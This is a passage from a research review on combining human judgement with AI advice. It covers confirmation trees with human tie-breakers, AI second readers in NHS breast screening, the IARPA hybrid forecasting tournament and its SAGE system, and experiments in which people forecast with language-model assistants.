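The tree also discards most of the information in a probability forecast. Berger and colleagues converted every human forecast above 50% into a "yes" and every one below into a "no", so 51% and 99% counted as the same answer. Under this rule, an analyst at 80% and a machine at 55% would agree, and their 25-point gap would go unreviewed. The study measured the share of correct answers, which can rise without any improvement in the Brier score. A forecasting team would have to define disagreement as a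 gap in probability and decide how to combine the three forecasts, and these results don't cover either step.

### Compared with ordinary AI advice

Most organisations that use AI for decisions show the machine's answer to one expert, who makes the final decision. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compares this arrangement with the tree on ten published datasets containing more than 41,000 human judgements. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, classifying growths seen during colonoscopies, and spotting fake hotel reviews and false headlines. The machines' accuracy ranged from 52% to 87%.

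The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). The gain was close to zero for judging whether beer reviews were positive and between six and seven points for identifying fake hotel reviews. The interval included zero in four of the ten datasets, so the evidence for an overall gain is much stronger than the evidence for a gain in every dataset.

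The difference arises when human and machine disagree, which happened in about a third of cases. In these cases, people who saw the machine's advice adopted it only 34% of the time when it was right, and rejected it 80% of the time when it was wrong. Tie-breakers, who judged the case without seeing anyone's answer, sided with the machine 71% of the time when it was right and against it 47% of the time when it was wrong.

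The tree is worse than people with advice at stopping the machine's errors. It was 11.9 points less accurate than they were when the machine was wrong, and 10.4 points more accurate when the machine was right. The tree was more accurate overall because the machines were right 77% of the time on average. If those two differences stayed the same, its advantage would disappear once the machine's accuracy fell to about 53%. An organisation whose model deteriorates without anyone noticing would therefore lose more accuracy with a tie-breaker than with ordinary advice.

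In every 100 cases, the machine was right and the human wrong in about 21, and the reverse was true in about 13. Applying the adoption rates to these 34 disagreements gives roughly 17.5 correct answers with advice and 21 with a tie-breaker. Always accepting the machine's answer would also give 21. These figures are rounded averages over very different tasks, and they reproduce the measured gain only roughly. They suggest that, on average, having a second human settle disagreements was about as accurate as letting the machine settle them.

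Berger and colleagues explain the weakness of advice with signal detection theory, a method for separating how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they answer "yes". Here "yes" means accepting the machine's answer. If *HR* is the rate of accepting correct advice, *FAR* the rate of accepting wrong advice, and *z* the function that converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, then

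$$d' = z(\text{HR}) - z(\text{FAR}), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(\text{HR}) + z(\text{FAR})\,]$$

The measure *d′* is the ability to tell right advice from wrong, and 0 means no ability. A positive *c* means a general reluctance to accept advice. The researchers conclude that people with advice don't distinguish good advice well enough and take too little of it.

In the pooled data, people given advice accepted it 34% of the time when it was right and 20% when it was wrong. That gives a *d′* (ability to tell right advice from wrong) of about 0.43 and a *c* (reluctance to accept advice) of about 0.63. Tie-breakers sided with the machine 71% of the time when it was right and 53% when it was wrong. Treating those as acceptance rates gives a *d′* of about 0.48, which is only slightly higher, but a much lower *c* of about −0.31. Tie-breakers seem to do better mostly because they are less reluctant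 to accept the machine's answer, having no earlier answer of their own to defend.

Explaining the machine's reasoning to the person with the final say did not usually make that person as accurate as the tree. Across 16 versions of advice with explanations, the tree was more accurate in 11, about equal in two and less accurate in three. Those three all came from the hotel reviews, where people working alone were right only 51% of the time. A tie-breaker who is guessing can't reliably settle disagreements, so accepting the machine's advice more often would have been better there.

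The tie-breaker's skill matters just as much in ordinary cases. In the studies where the same people worked with and without AI, the researchers sorted participants into thirds by their unaided accuracy. Compared with using AI advice, someone from the bottom third did 17 points better in a tree with a tie-breaker from the top third, but about one point worse when the tie-breaker was also from the bottom third. A hospital with a few outstanding diagnosticians would do well to reserve them for cases where the first expert and the AI disagree.

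### What the rates would mean for the unsure cases

The expert in the earlier example was unsure of 300 of her 1,000 judgements. If the errors are independent, the machine's answer differs from hers on 135 of those. She is wrong on 90 of these and right on 45. The rates from the ten datasets then give the following results.

| Who settles the disagreement | Errors corrected | Correct answers lost | Net change |
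|---|---|---|---|
| The same expert, after seeing the machine's answer | 31 | 9 | +22 |
| A tie-breaker | 64 | 24 | +40 |
| The machine | 90 | 45 | +45 |

Using a second expert as a tie-breaker achieves most of the gain from outright replacement, but requires 135 extra human judgements. Ordinary advice achieves about half the gain without a second person, though the first expert has to look at those cases again.

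This example is only an illustration, because it takes rates from disagreements of every kind and applies them to cases on which the expert already felt unsure. Cohen and colleagues found that students with the lowest confidence switched to the AI's answer in 82% of disagreements, so advice would probably do better on these cases than the table suggests. The tie-breaker's figures of 71% and 47% also come from other tasks. If the tie-breaker were right on 60% of these cases, as the expert is, and their errors were independent, the tree's formula would give a net gain of 36.

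### Reanalysis and live use

In both of these 2026 studies, the researchers assembled the tree's decisions afterwards from judgements that people had made separately, without running it as a working procedure. Nobody therefore knew that they were breaking a tie. A real tie-breaker would know that the case was disputed, and might take longer, grow more cautious or guess which answer came from the machine. For four of the ten advice datasets, different people had worked with and without AI, so the researchers had to compare groups to infer how often advice changed minds.

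This method also requires many extra judgements. In the advice study, the share of cases needing a tie-breaker ranged from 20% for expert endoscopists to 49% for fake hotel reviews. Whether a few points of accuracy justify that extra work depends on how much harm an error does, and the studies don't estimate the harm or the work in comparable terms.

### Showing the second human's opinion instead

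An organisation might try to get the same benefit more simply by showing the decision-maker a colleague's opinion next to the machine's. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) tested this in earlier experiments, reported in *Does More Advice Help?*. Participants judged whether each of 20 film reviews was positive or negative. Everyone saw the answers of an AI model that was right on 15 of the 20, and some also saw another online worker's answers.

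In the first experiment, with 428 people, seeing a peer's opinion reduced over-reliance on the AI but increased under-reliance, and accuracy did not change significantly. Participants spent more time on each review when the peers often disagreed with the AI. In a second experiment, with 516 people, some were told that the extra opinion came from another AI. The label did not change the pattern. In two of the four conditions with a second opinion, accuracy was significantly lower than without one.

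Participants became less likely to follow the AI when a peer contradicted it, whether the AI was right or wrong. Since the AI was right on three-quarters of the reviews, many of the objections were mistaken. Lu and colleagues also deliberately chose some peers who seldom agreed with the AI. A peer who agreed with it on only six of 20 reviews could be right on at most 11, so these peers were poor advisers, and the results are weaker evidence of the effect a competent colleague's opinion would have.

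The third experiment had 336 participants, and those offered a second opinion saw it only if they asked. Under-reliance still rose, and the fall in over-reliance was no longer significant. Among those who asked, over-reliance appeared to fall without a rise in under-reliance, but only when the second opinions came from peers who usually agreed with the AI. This finding comes from an exploratory analysis of a self-selected group.

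In the experiments by Lu and colleagues, participants saw the opinions of a machine and a second human before recording their own, and had to weigh them up themselves. In the confirmation tree, by contrast, the first expert answers before being told about the machine. The second human judges only the cases where the expert and the machine disagree, and that judgement settles the case.

In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists reviewed mammograms already marked by a first reader, either another radiologist or an AI. When the first readings were equally right or wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the AI had read first, mainly because reviewers removed more of its false alarms. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI first (80.8% against 85.0%), because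 the AI had raised more false alarms. Reviewers agreed with a human first reader in 93% of readings and with the AI in 80%. A second expert who can see a colleague's answer may accept it too readily, which is a reason to keep the tie-breaker's judgement independent.

### Human tie-breakers in British breast screening

Britain's National Health Service (NHS) already has two people read each mammogram, and further readers arbitrate when they disagree. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when an AI from Google replaces the second reader, using past mammograms from 45,602 women at two London centres. Unlike the two reanalyses, the study had people settle the disputes. Working in pairs, 22 readers decided every case that needed arbitration, whether the second reader was the AI or the original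 person. Because the mammograms were old, the decisions did not affect anyone's care.

The final results were about equal. The workflow with AI found 49.2% of cancers, against 48.0% with two human readers, and correctly cleared 96.8% of healthy women, against 96.5%. The detection rates look low because the study counted every cancer diagnosed within 39 months, including many that were probably too faint to see at the time. Initial human readings fell by 46%. But arbitrations rose from 891 to 2,158 at the centre that arbitrates only disagreements, which is the closest match to the confirmation tree. Even so, the researchers estimate that total reading time there fell by 36%.

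The arbitrators also discarded most of the AI's early detections. Before arbitration, the first human reader or the AI had recalled about a third of the cancers that were later found between screenings or at the next round. After arbitration, only 8% to 9% of those cancers were still marked for recall. With two human readers, the share fell from 13% to 15% before arbitration to just under 6% after it. The arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer, and the original screening had missed 80 of those cancers.

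Overruling the AI was sometimes reasonable. The researchers knew where the cancer was for 84 of the 93 women, and in 36 of these cases the AI had marked the wrong place. Although the AI was right to recall these women, an arbitrator who looked at the marked area would have found no cancer there. In another 24 cases, the AI had marked only the cancer.

These arbitrators were not independent as the tree requires. Xi and Golden (2026) explain in *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* that the pairs saw the first reader's opinion, the AI's decision and the areas the AI had highlighted. It is uncertain whether hiding this information would have saved more of the early detections. A reader who hadn't seen it would have had no reason to distrust the AI, but also no hint of where to look for a cancer that earlier readers had missed. A human arbitrator is likely to repeat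 the first reader's mistake in cases that nearly all humans get wrong.

*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports a live NHS test in which the AI flagged 1,345 cases, 12.4% of the total, for additional arbitration by senior readers. They recalled 55 of these women for further tests and found 11 cancers, or one for every 122 extra reviews. About 90% of the reviews took no longer than a routine reading, which averages 59 seconds. In a simulation with a stricter cut-off, the AI would have flagged 896 cases, including 10 of the 11 cancers.

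## The US intelligence tournament that gave forecasters statistical models

One of the two sets of geopolitical forecasts that Berger and colleagues reused comes from the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. IARPA launched the programme in August 2017 to predict elections, conflicts, disease outbreaks and economic indicators more accurately by combining the strengths of people and machines (IARPA, 2017). An earlier IARPA tournament had already improved methods for pooling many people's forecasts. The new programme tested whether adding statistical models could make well-pooled forecasts more accurate.

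ExecutiveBiz lists three winners of research contracts: HRL Laboratories, Raytheon's subsidiary BBN Technologies, and the University of Southern California. HRL planned to treat algorithms as members of the crowd, equal to the human forecasters (*HRL Researchers Receive IARPA Award for Hybrid Forecasting Competition*, 2017). The Southern California team built SAGE (Synergistic Anticipation of Geopolitical Events).

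SAGE showed forecasters a model's forecast on every question with suitable data, not just when their judgement seemed uncertain, and they saw it before giving their own answer. Its evaluation gave some forecasters the model's help, withheld it from others, and scored both groups on real events. Later experiments with language models followed the same pattern.

### What forecasters saw

Every question offered two to five possible answers, and forecasters gave each one a probability, with the total adding up to 100%. Morstatter, Galstyan and colleagues (2019), in *SAGE*, give the example of a question about where Japan's Nikkei share index would close on 11 January 2019: below 20,550, between 20,550 and 21,750, or above 21,750. The page showed a chart of the index's past values. Some users also saw a line extending the chart into the future, with a shaded band for the model's 95% confidence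 interval.

The line usually came from an ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average) model, a standard method that predicts a series from its own recent values and the model's recent errors, without using news. To turn the line into probabilities, the system assumed that the model's errors followed a normal distribution and calculated how much of that distribution fell within each answer's range. For example, if the model had predicted 20,900 with a standard deviation of 500, the three answers would have received 24.2%, 71.3% and 4.5%.

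Many questions, such as whether Pakistan would carry out or suffer a military attack before a given date, had no such series. For these, SAGE could use a database of political events to show how often similar events had occurred.

The competition used a version of the Brier score that adds up the squared errors for every possible answer. It runs from 0 to 2. On a yes-or-no question it is twice the score defined earlier, so a 50% forecast scores 0.5 instead of 0.25. For ordered answers, a variant penalises near misses less. If the Nikkei had closed above 21,750, a forecaster who was certain of the middle range would have scored 1, and one who was certain of the lowest range would have scored 2.

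### A discouraging first trial

IARPA ran a first trial in 2018 with volunteers and paid workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. In *Assessing Amazon Turker and automated machine forecasts in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition* (2018), Beger and Ward, who had built SAGE's forecasting module, analysed 48,931 forecasts on 156 questions. Volunteers had an average Brier score of 0.32, the machine 0.39 and the paid workers 0.43. Volunteers who saw neither charts nor model forecasts scored 0.30, those who could see only charts scored 0.25, and those who could see both scored 0.37.

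The volunteers who could see charts also did best on questions that had no chart, so something else must have distinguished them, and these figures alone don't establish that charts help or models hurt. After Beger and Ward adjusted for the kind of forecaster and the kind of question, charts still helped slightly and model forecasts still hurt slightly, but all these factors together explained less than 1% of the variation in scores.

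The machine did better on some kinds of question than on others.

| Question type | Questions | Machine | Paid workers | Volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Killings by Boko Haram in Nigeria | 2 | 0.355 | 0.504 | 0.648 |
| Political violence and protest, five answers | 4 | 0.371 | 0.554 | 0.790 |
| Computer hacking incidents | 2 | 0.231 | 0.321 | 0.517 |
| World food prices | 3 | 0.386 | 0.220 | 0.121 |
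| US financial data | 2 | 0.580 | 0.488 | 0.290 |
| Oil production | 5 | 0.283 | 0.222 | 0.209 |

There were few questions of each type, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Beger and Ward suggest that the machine had an advantage on questions that required counting events in raw records, which many users could not easily do. On monthly statistics, people could use news published since the last official figure.

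People could also consult the correct source when the model had the wrong data. The official figures for Iraq's oil production came in PDF reports that SAGE's software could not easily read, so the team substituted another source, which put production in the wrong answer range. On this question, volunteers who could see the chart and the model forecast did worse, scoring 0.45, than volunteers who could see neither, who scored 0.11. This is weak evidence of over-reliance, because volunteers who saw only the faulty chart scored 0.07, and the 0.11 and 0.07 scores are based on five forecasts each.

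### The main test

The larger trial ran from April to November 2019, with 398 questions and 1,085 paid online workers. *Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) reports the results for SAGE, whose 547 forecasters received $20 a week for making at least five forecasts. The researchers randomly assigned them to see charts only, charts with an ARIMA forecast, or charts with a choice of models whose settings they could adjust. Charts were available for 177 of the questions.

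The human-only comparison group was another 538 people from the same recruitment pool. They used a separate platform, run by IARPA's evaluation team, that had no charts or model forecasts. Differences between this group and SAGE's users could therefore come from the platform as well as from machine assistance.

The next table compares individual forecasters. Because some questions were much harder than others, the researchers rescaled the scores on each question to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A negative score is better than average.

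| What forecasters could see | People | Mean | Median | Cut-off for the best quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No charts or models (comparison group) | 538 | −0.021 | −0.259 | −0.486 |
| Charts | 190 | 0.051 | −0.156 | −0.472 |
| Charts and a model forecast | 158 | 0.039 | −0.198 | −0.537 |
| Charts and adjustable models | 199 | 0.002 | −0.196 | −0.508 |

The typical forecaster with a model did slightly better than one with charts alone, but no better than the comparison group. Those with a model came out ahead only among the best quarter of forecasters. Benjamin and colleagues conclude that model forecasts help skilled forecasters but not average ones. That is plausible, but scores in the group with the ARIMA forecast were also the most spread out, so that group would have had some unusually good scores even if skill played no part. Letting forecasters adjust the models brought no clear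 benefit, and they rarely did so.

### How SAGE pooled the forecasts

SAGE's official answer to each question was a weighted average of many forecasts, updated daily. The system kept only the most recent 40% of the human forecasts on a question and gave less weight to the older of these. It gave more weight to people who had good records, revised often and in small steps, or wrote longer explanations with more sources and numbers.

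It then corrected for two opposite errors. Individuals tend to be overconfident, so the system moved their forecasts towards the middle. An average of many forecasts tends to be too cautious, partly because each person has only some of the evidence, so the system moved the average back towards 0 or 100%. One common formula for this second step, given here as an illustration, is

$$p' = \frac{p^a}{p^a + (1-p)^a}$$

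An average of 70% becomes 78% when *a* = 1.5. The most accurate version of SAGE applied little of this correction. It made its pooled forecasts less extreme at the start of the season and slightly more extreme by the end.

Finally, the system added the machine. On questions with a time series, the best version counted a model forecast as equal to those of eight people of average skill; on other questions, where the models were cruder, it counted as four. Leaving out the confidence corrections, the pooled probability on a time-series question was roughly

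$$P = \frac{\sum_i w_i h_i + 8m}{\sum_i w_i + 8}$$

where *h* is each person's forecast, *w* that person's weight (1 for average skill) and *m* the model's forecast. If only two average people have answered, the model has 80% of the weight. If 72 have answered, it has 10%.

### Where the gain came from

The best official version of SAGE had a Brier score of 0.3065, compared with 0.3398 for the best version based on the comparison group alone. SAGE's score was about 10% lower, an improvement of about an eighth of a standard deviation. Each side could submit up to 40 official versions, and both scores are for the version that turned out best.

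SAGE's best version used the comparison group's forecasts as well as those of its own users. It therefore drew on about twice as many people as the comparison group, so the 10% should not all be credited to the machine. Benjamin and colleagues reran the season to measure how much each part of the system contributed to the difference of 0.0333.

| Step added | Approximate share of the gain |
|---|---|
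| SAGE's pooling formula, applied to the comparison group's forecasts | 31% |
| The forecasts of SAGE's own users | 66% |
| Model forecasts, added to the pool | 3% |

The largest share is also the hardest to interpret. SAGE's users added 547 opinions, and some of the people who gave them had seen charts, model forecasts or training materials. The reruns cannot separate the effect of the extra people from the effect of this help.

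Limiting the comparison to questions for which SAGE's strongest model was available better isolates the models' effect. On those questions, the pooled forecasts of people who had seen a model's prediction scored 6% better than those of people who had not. Adding model forecasts to the pool improved the score by another 2% to 3%. Showing people the model forecasts appeared to help more than adding them to the pool, but neither effect was statistically significant on its own.

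The size of the crowd helps explain the small gain from pooling. The two groups made about 153,000 forecasts, or 384 per question. Even after the system dropped the oldest 60%, a typical question would have had about 154 human forecasts when it closed. Ignoring the other weights, a model with a weight of eight would have made up roughly 5% of the pooled forecast.

The models helped more when fewer people answered. When Benjamin and colleagues removed forecasters at random, the pooled forecasts got worse, but less so when the models were included. They see this as the main practical benefit, because an agency could cover more questions with the same staff, but they tested it only by simulation.

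Matching forecasters to questions helped about as much as the models did. A system that recommended questions to each user, based partly on their record with similar ones, lowered Brier scores by up to 7%. In a simulation, periodically dropping the weakest forecasters and capping the number of forecasts on popular questions improved the simple average's Brier score from 0.397 to 0.375, using only 38% of the forecasts.

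### Knowing when to trust the model

On 153 questions, two simple models on their own beat the average human forecast and were slightly less accurate than the best pool of human forecasts. More complicated models, including a neural network, did worse. Most of the bad machine forecasts resulted from faulty or unsuitable data, and Benjamin and colleagues say they should have covered fewer questions and checked the data more carefully.

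People and models also did well on different questions. The best model's scores had a correlation of only 0.3 with those of a human pool, so choosing the better of the two for each question could improve forecasts considerably. But the researchers found no feature of a question that clearly predicted which would do better. In the first trial, models had done better on counts of violent events and people had done better on prices, but this pattern did not become a usable rule.

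Towards the end of the season, Benjamin and colleagues trained a model to predict which machine forecasts would fail. It identified forecasts that would do worse than an equal split between the answers with an AUC of 0.69 (guessing would give 0.5), and forecasts that would beat the human pool with an AUC of 0.60. They thought this might be enough to filter out likely bad forecasts, but the competition ended before they could try it. The filter would have been a predicted-error trigger applied to the machine instead of the expert.

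### How far people moved towards the machine

SAGE did not ask people for a forecast before showing them the model's, so nobody can observe directly how much each person changed their mind. Abeliuk, Benjamin and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters*, estimated it by comparing two groups of unpaid volunteers. Both saw charts, but only one saw model forecasts. The researchers used the other group's forecasts to estimate what people would have answered without the model, and assumed that each final forecast *y* was a mixture:

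$$y = \alpha x + (1-\alpha)m$$

Here *x* is the person's own view, *m* is the machine's forecast and *α* is the weight on *x*. The average *α* was 0.86, so the weight on *m* was 14%. With those weights, the analyst in the first example, who put the chance of a rate cut at 80% and then saw the machine's forecast of 45%, would have moved only to about 75%.

The spread of the forecasts supports this estimate. If everyone moves part of the way towards the same number, the variance of their forecasts shrinks to *α*² times its original value. The variance was 0.073 without the model forecasts and 0.052 with them, which implies an *α* of about 0.84.

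More skilled forecasters gave the machine about 15% of the weight, and less skilled ones about 7%. The more skilled group gave it more weight on questions where it did well compared with people, but the less skilled group showed no clear sign of doing this. Both groups gave the machine more weight when it supported the answer they already favoured, and this bias was stronger among the less skilled.

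Giving the machine a weight of only 14% seems to have done little harm to accuracy, although it looks like severe under-reliance. Abeliuk and colleagues simulated how accuracy would have changed if people had trusted the machine more or less than they did. More trust improved accuracy on questions where the machine beat at least half of the people who worked without it, but reduced accuracy by at least as much on the other questions. Unless forecasters had good reason to expect the machine to do better than people, they were right to rely mainly on their own views.

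In simulations, forecasts improved when forecasters were better at spotting the questions on which the statistical models were strong, and Abeliuk and colleagues suggest telling forecasters how well a model is likely to do on each question. The low weight forecasters gave the models is ambiguous, since the method cannot distinguish distrust of the models from confidence in one's own view. The finding also does not carry over to much stronger models, because the tournament's models were simple extrapolations of a single data series and about as accurate as the forecasters who saw them. Giving the same 14% weight to AI systems that now rival superforecasters would lose far more accuracy.

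### Good Judgment's counterclaim

Good Judgment, which sells forecasts by superforecasters and so has a commercial interest in the result, says on its website that 100 superforecasters beat hybrid systems that combined machine learning with forecasts from more than 1,000 people. The page makes this claim in one sentence, without scores, under a heading that claims victory over "all head-to-head competitors". Longterm Wiki's *The Superforecasters Track Record* preserves a copy of the page.

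The result is still plausible, because selecting good forecasters has a large effect. *Superforecasters* (Karvetski, 2021), another Good Judgment publication, compared 219 superforecasters with 14,179 members of the company's public forecasting site on 108 questions. It matched forecasts on the same question and the same day, so neither group could benefit from later news. The pooled forecasts had a Brier score of 0.146 for superforecasters and 0.195 for the public. Choosing better forecasters lowered the score by 25% without machine assistance. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2024), which compares prediction markets with forecasting polls, finds that elite forecasters have an advantage in both and recommends small, select crowds.

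SAGE's total advantage over its comparison group was about 10%. If a hybrid system had improved the public forecasters' 0.195 by that much, it would have scored about 0.176, still well behind the superforecasters. The figures come from different questions and crowds, so this is only a rough illustration. But it shows that superforecasters could beat a hybrid system even if the machine had improved every forecast in it.

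A win for the superforecasters would help a customer choose between the two services as they stood, provided both had answered the same questions at the same time. It would not show whether the models helped the people who had them. Testing that for superforecasters would require giving the models to a random half of them and comparing the two halves. If Benjamin and colleagues are right that skilled forecasters gain most from model forecasts, the half with the models might well have won.

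## Language-model assistants for human forecasters

SAGE's users could see a model's forecast but could not question it. A language model can supply facts, propose a number, defend it and criticise the forecaster's reasoning. Researchers have mostly tested such assistants by letting people consult them on every question, without a system to flag uncertain forecasts.

### A good adviser and a deliberately poor one

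In *AI-augmented predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2025) analysed forecasts from 991 people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. On 21 November 2023, each person forecast six quantities for the end of that year. Participants received $5 and could win one of three $100 prizes for accuracy. Everyone had to send at least one message to an AI assistant, and could then use it as much as they liked.

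The researchers randomly gave each person one of three assistants. Two ran on GPT-4-Turbo, then a leading model from OpenAI, without internet access. The researchers prompted the good assistant to act as a superforecaster by starting from base rates (how often similar things have happened), adjusting for current information, weighing the evidence on both sides and giving a range of uncertainty. They prompted the poor assistant to ignore base rates, take an extreme position, admit no uncertainty and present itself as an excellent forecaster. The control group used DaVinci-003, an older and weaker model instructed not to give forecasts.

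A participant's error was the distance between the forecast and the true number. The researchers limited the influence of extreme errors, then divided each error by the standard deviation of the control group's errors on the same question. Lower scores are better. The table also shows how far off each assistant was when the researchers asked it directly for a forecast.

| Question | Good assistant alone | Poor assistant alone | Control group | People with good assistant | People with poor assistant |
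|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US transport share index | 6% too low | 13% too high | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Migrants reaching Europe by sea | 20% too high | 471% too high | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Bitcoin's hash rate | 49% too low | 57% too high | 1.99 | 2.10 | 1.47 |
| Commercial flights worldwide | 4% too low | 46% too high | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| AI papers posted online in December | 55% too low | 322% too high | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
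| Roubles per US dollar | 15% too low | 70% too high | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Average | | | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |

Average error was 24% lower with the good assistant and 28% lower with the poor one than in the control group. The difference between the two assistants was not statistically significant, even though the poor one's own forecasts were worse on all six questions.

The bitcoin question distorts this comparison. It asked for the network's hash rate, which is how many trillion calculations its computers make per second. The correct answer was in the hundreds of millions. Many participants may have confused the hash rate with bitcoin's price, which was then in the tens of thousands of dollars, and the error in an answer that low is nearly as large as the true value. The median answer among users of the poor assistant was about 100,000 times higher than in the other groups, and so much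 closer to the truth. These users were also at most half as likely to give a number that could have been a price. Schoenegger and colleagues are unsure why the groups differed in this way.

Without the bitcoin question, the good assistant reduced error by 41% and the poor one by 29%, and the difference was significant. The researchers dropped the question only after seeing the results. Dropping it is reasonable, since a mix-up between two quantities is weak evidence of forecasting skill, but with five questions left, one more odd question could change the ranking again.

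### Why poor advice helped

The poor assistant's benefit doesn't depend on the bitcoin question, so it needs another explanation. The simplest is anchoring, meaning that people who had no idea of the right number received one of roughly the right size and moved towards it. In an experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), 69 people made a forecast and then saw advice. Participants moved on average 41% of the way towards a personal AI's number.

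Suppose there are 100,000 flights and the assistant answers 146,000, which is 46% too high. Someone who first guessed a million and moves 41% of the way towards that answer ends up at about 650,000, which cuts the error from 900,000 to 550,000. Someone who first guessed exactly right and moves by the same share ends up about 19,000 too high. If enough people start with guesses that are far off, the average error falls even though the advice makes good forecasts worse.

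Poor advice seems to have helped people who would otherwise have been wildly wrong, but made the typical forecast worse. Excluding bitcoin, the control group's mean error was 0.67 but its median error, averaged over the questions, was only 0.15, so a minority of huge errors dominated the mean. With the poor assistant, the mean fell to 0.47 while the median rose to 0.28. The good assistant lowered both, to 0.40 and 0.11. Schoenegger and colleagues also found that most of the poor assistant's advantage came from fewer forecasts reaching the limit they had set for extreme errors.

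Byun and Wilder give a theoretical reason why weak forecasters can use a weaker adviser. In their model, if *v* is the fraction of noise in a person's forecasts, the largest reduction in mean squared error that she can be sure of is

$$\text{guaranteed gain} = \frac{(\delta v - \gamma)^2}{\text{variance of the machine's forecasts}}$$

provided that *δv* is greater than *γ*. As before, *δ* is the weakest link between machine forecast and truth that she considers possible, and *γ* the largest shared error. Take *δ* = 0.4 and *γ* = 0.1, and let outcomes and machine forecasts both have a variance of 1. A person whose forecasts are one-quarter noise can be sure of no gain. If they are three-quarters noise, she can be sure of reducing her error from 0.75 to at most 0.71. The formula describes a careful user who knows how noisy her own forecasts are, which few of the Prolific participants can have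 known.

Schoenegger and colleagues favour a different explanation, that discussing numbers and uncertainty with a capable model made people think harder. The experiment provides little evidence for or against this, because it doesn't separate the effect of thinking harder from that of adopting a number. Discussing uncertainty can hardly explain why the poor assistant helped, since its prompt forbade it to acknowledge uncertainty. A third group that discussed the questions with GPT-4-Turbo without numerical forecasts would have helped to separate the two explanations.

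The control group also makes the gain hard to interpret. Its assistant, DaVinci-003, was both a weaker model and barred from forecasting, so the gain could come from either difference. No group worked without an assistant, because the researchers wanted everyone to spend time with a chat window so that the control group would not rush. They doubt that DaVinci-003 affected accuracy much, but if it distracted or misled people, the gain over unaided forecasting would be smaller than 24% to 28%.

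### Forecaster skill and question difficulty

Both assistants helped the more skilled half of participants about as much as the less skilled half, although the researchers had expected less skilled forecasters to benefit more. They measured skill with three short probability questions, such as whether the Speaker of the US House of Representatives would lose his post that year, and by asking participants to guess other people's average answers.

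This was a weak test because the measure hardly separated skilled from unskilled forecasters. In the control group, the better half's average error on the main questions was only 0.06 lower, which was not a significant difference. Within the margin of error, the assistants' effects could also differ between the halves by about 0.12, more than half of the good assistant's total effect of 0.21. The result is therefore compatible with the finding from SAGE that skilled forecasters gained most from a model.

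A tenth of the control group rated the difficulty of each question, and judged migrant arrivals and the bitcoin hash rate the hardest. Neither assistant's effect differed significantly between these two questions and the other four. Without the hash-rate question, the poor assistant helped significantly less on migrant arrivals, the only hard question left, than on the easy ones. But its forecast of migrant arrivals was nearly six times the true number, and this bad advice explains the result at least as well as the question's difficulty does.

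### Students predicting a behavioural experiment

Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, recorded what people thought before they consulted the AI. They recruited 226 people, mostly students, at the University of Auckland and analysed the forecasts of 223 of them. The task was to predict 24 results of an experiment on how observers judge men and women who show anger at work. Each result was the difference that anger made to a rating such as competence or dominance. The results were unpublished, so participants could not look them up.

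Participants had 25 minutes to make forecasts alone and another 25 to revise them. For the revision, 116 people could consult a chatbot running on GPT-4, and 107 could search the web but not use AI. The median squared error fell from 0.27 to 0.23 with GPT-4, a statistically significant improvement. With web search, it fell from 0.30 to 0.28, which was not significant. The two improvements did not differ significantly, so it is uncertain whether the chatbot users gained more than they would have from the same time with a search engine.

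Most of the students would have done better to copy GPT-4's forecasts. When the study's researchers asked it the questions 50 times, its median error was 0.09, the same as that of 119 researchers who had forecast the same results. The students with the chatbot improved on their own forecasts but closed only about a fifth of the gap between their first forecasts and GPT-4's, so they did not achieve complementarity. Under-reliance may explain some of the remaining gap, but the students also wrote their own prompts and may have received less accurate answers than the researchers did.

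Lippert and colleagues already knew the results when they wrote their prompt. This could have influenced the wording, though they limited the risk by committing to one prompt. The task may also have suited GPT-4. Gender made less difference than expected, so good predictions depended mainly on knowing how anger affects each kind of rating.

### Ming's pilot with prediction-market questions

An average can hide large differences in how people use an assistant. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026), released in July, reports a pilot with students and other adults in Berkeley, California. They worked in teams of three, but each person entered a separate forecast. Twelve teams had no AI, and 14 each had one of four language models, from small open models to Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Each team forecast ten questions, drawn at random from 30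 open on Polymarket, a real-money prediction market. In an interview for UC San Diego's *What skills do humans need to become robot proof*, Ming said groups had an hour for ten predictions, or six minutes each.

Ming then sorted the AI users into three groups by how they had worked. Scores are Brier scores multiplied by 100, so always answering 50% would score 25.

| Source of the forecast | People | Brier score × 100 |
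|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| People who adopted the AI's answer with little added reasoning ("Automators") | 24 | 10.4 |
| People who used the AI to check a prior guess ("Validators") | 9 | 31.7 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with the AI ("Cyborgs") | 9 | 3.8 |
| AI alone, average of four models | | 5.5 |
| Market price | | 3.5 |

The 42 people with AI averaged about 13.6, only slightly better than the people without it and far worse than the models alone. Large differences appear only when Ming divides the users by style.

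Those who checked a prior guess did worse than if they had answered 50% every time. Ming thinks they used the model to confirm what they already believed. In flagging systems, experts also give their judgement before they see the machine's answer. But the Auckland students followed the same order and their forecasts improved, so the order alone is unlikely to be the cause. If the effect is real, flags might work better when experts are also asked why their first answer could be wrong.

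The nine who reasoned back and forth had a lower average error than any of the four models, whose errors ranged from 4.6 to 7.1, but the difference from the models' average was not significant (*p* = 0.06). Their average error was slightly higher than the market's, although Ming writes that they matched or beat the market. The markets were open, so someone who copied the current price could have scored about as well.

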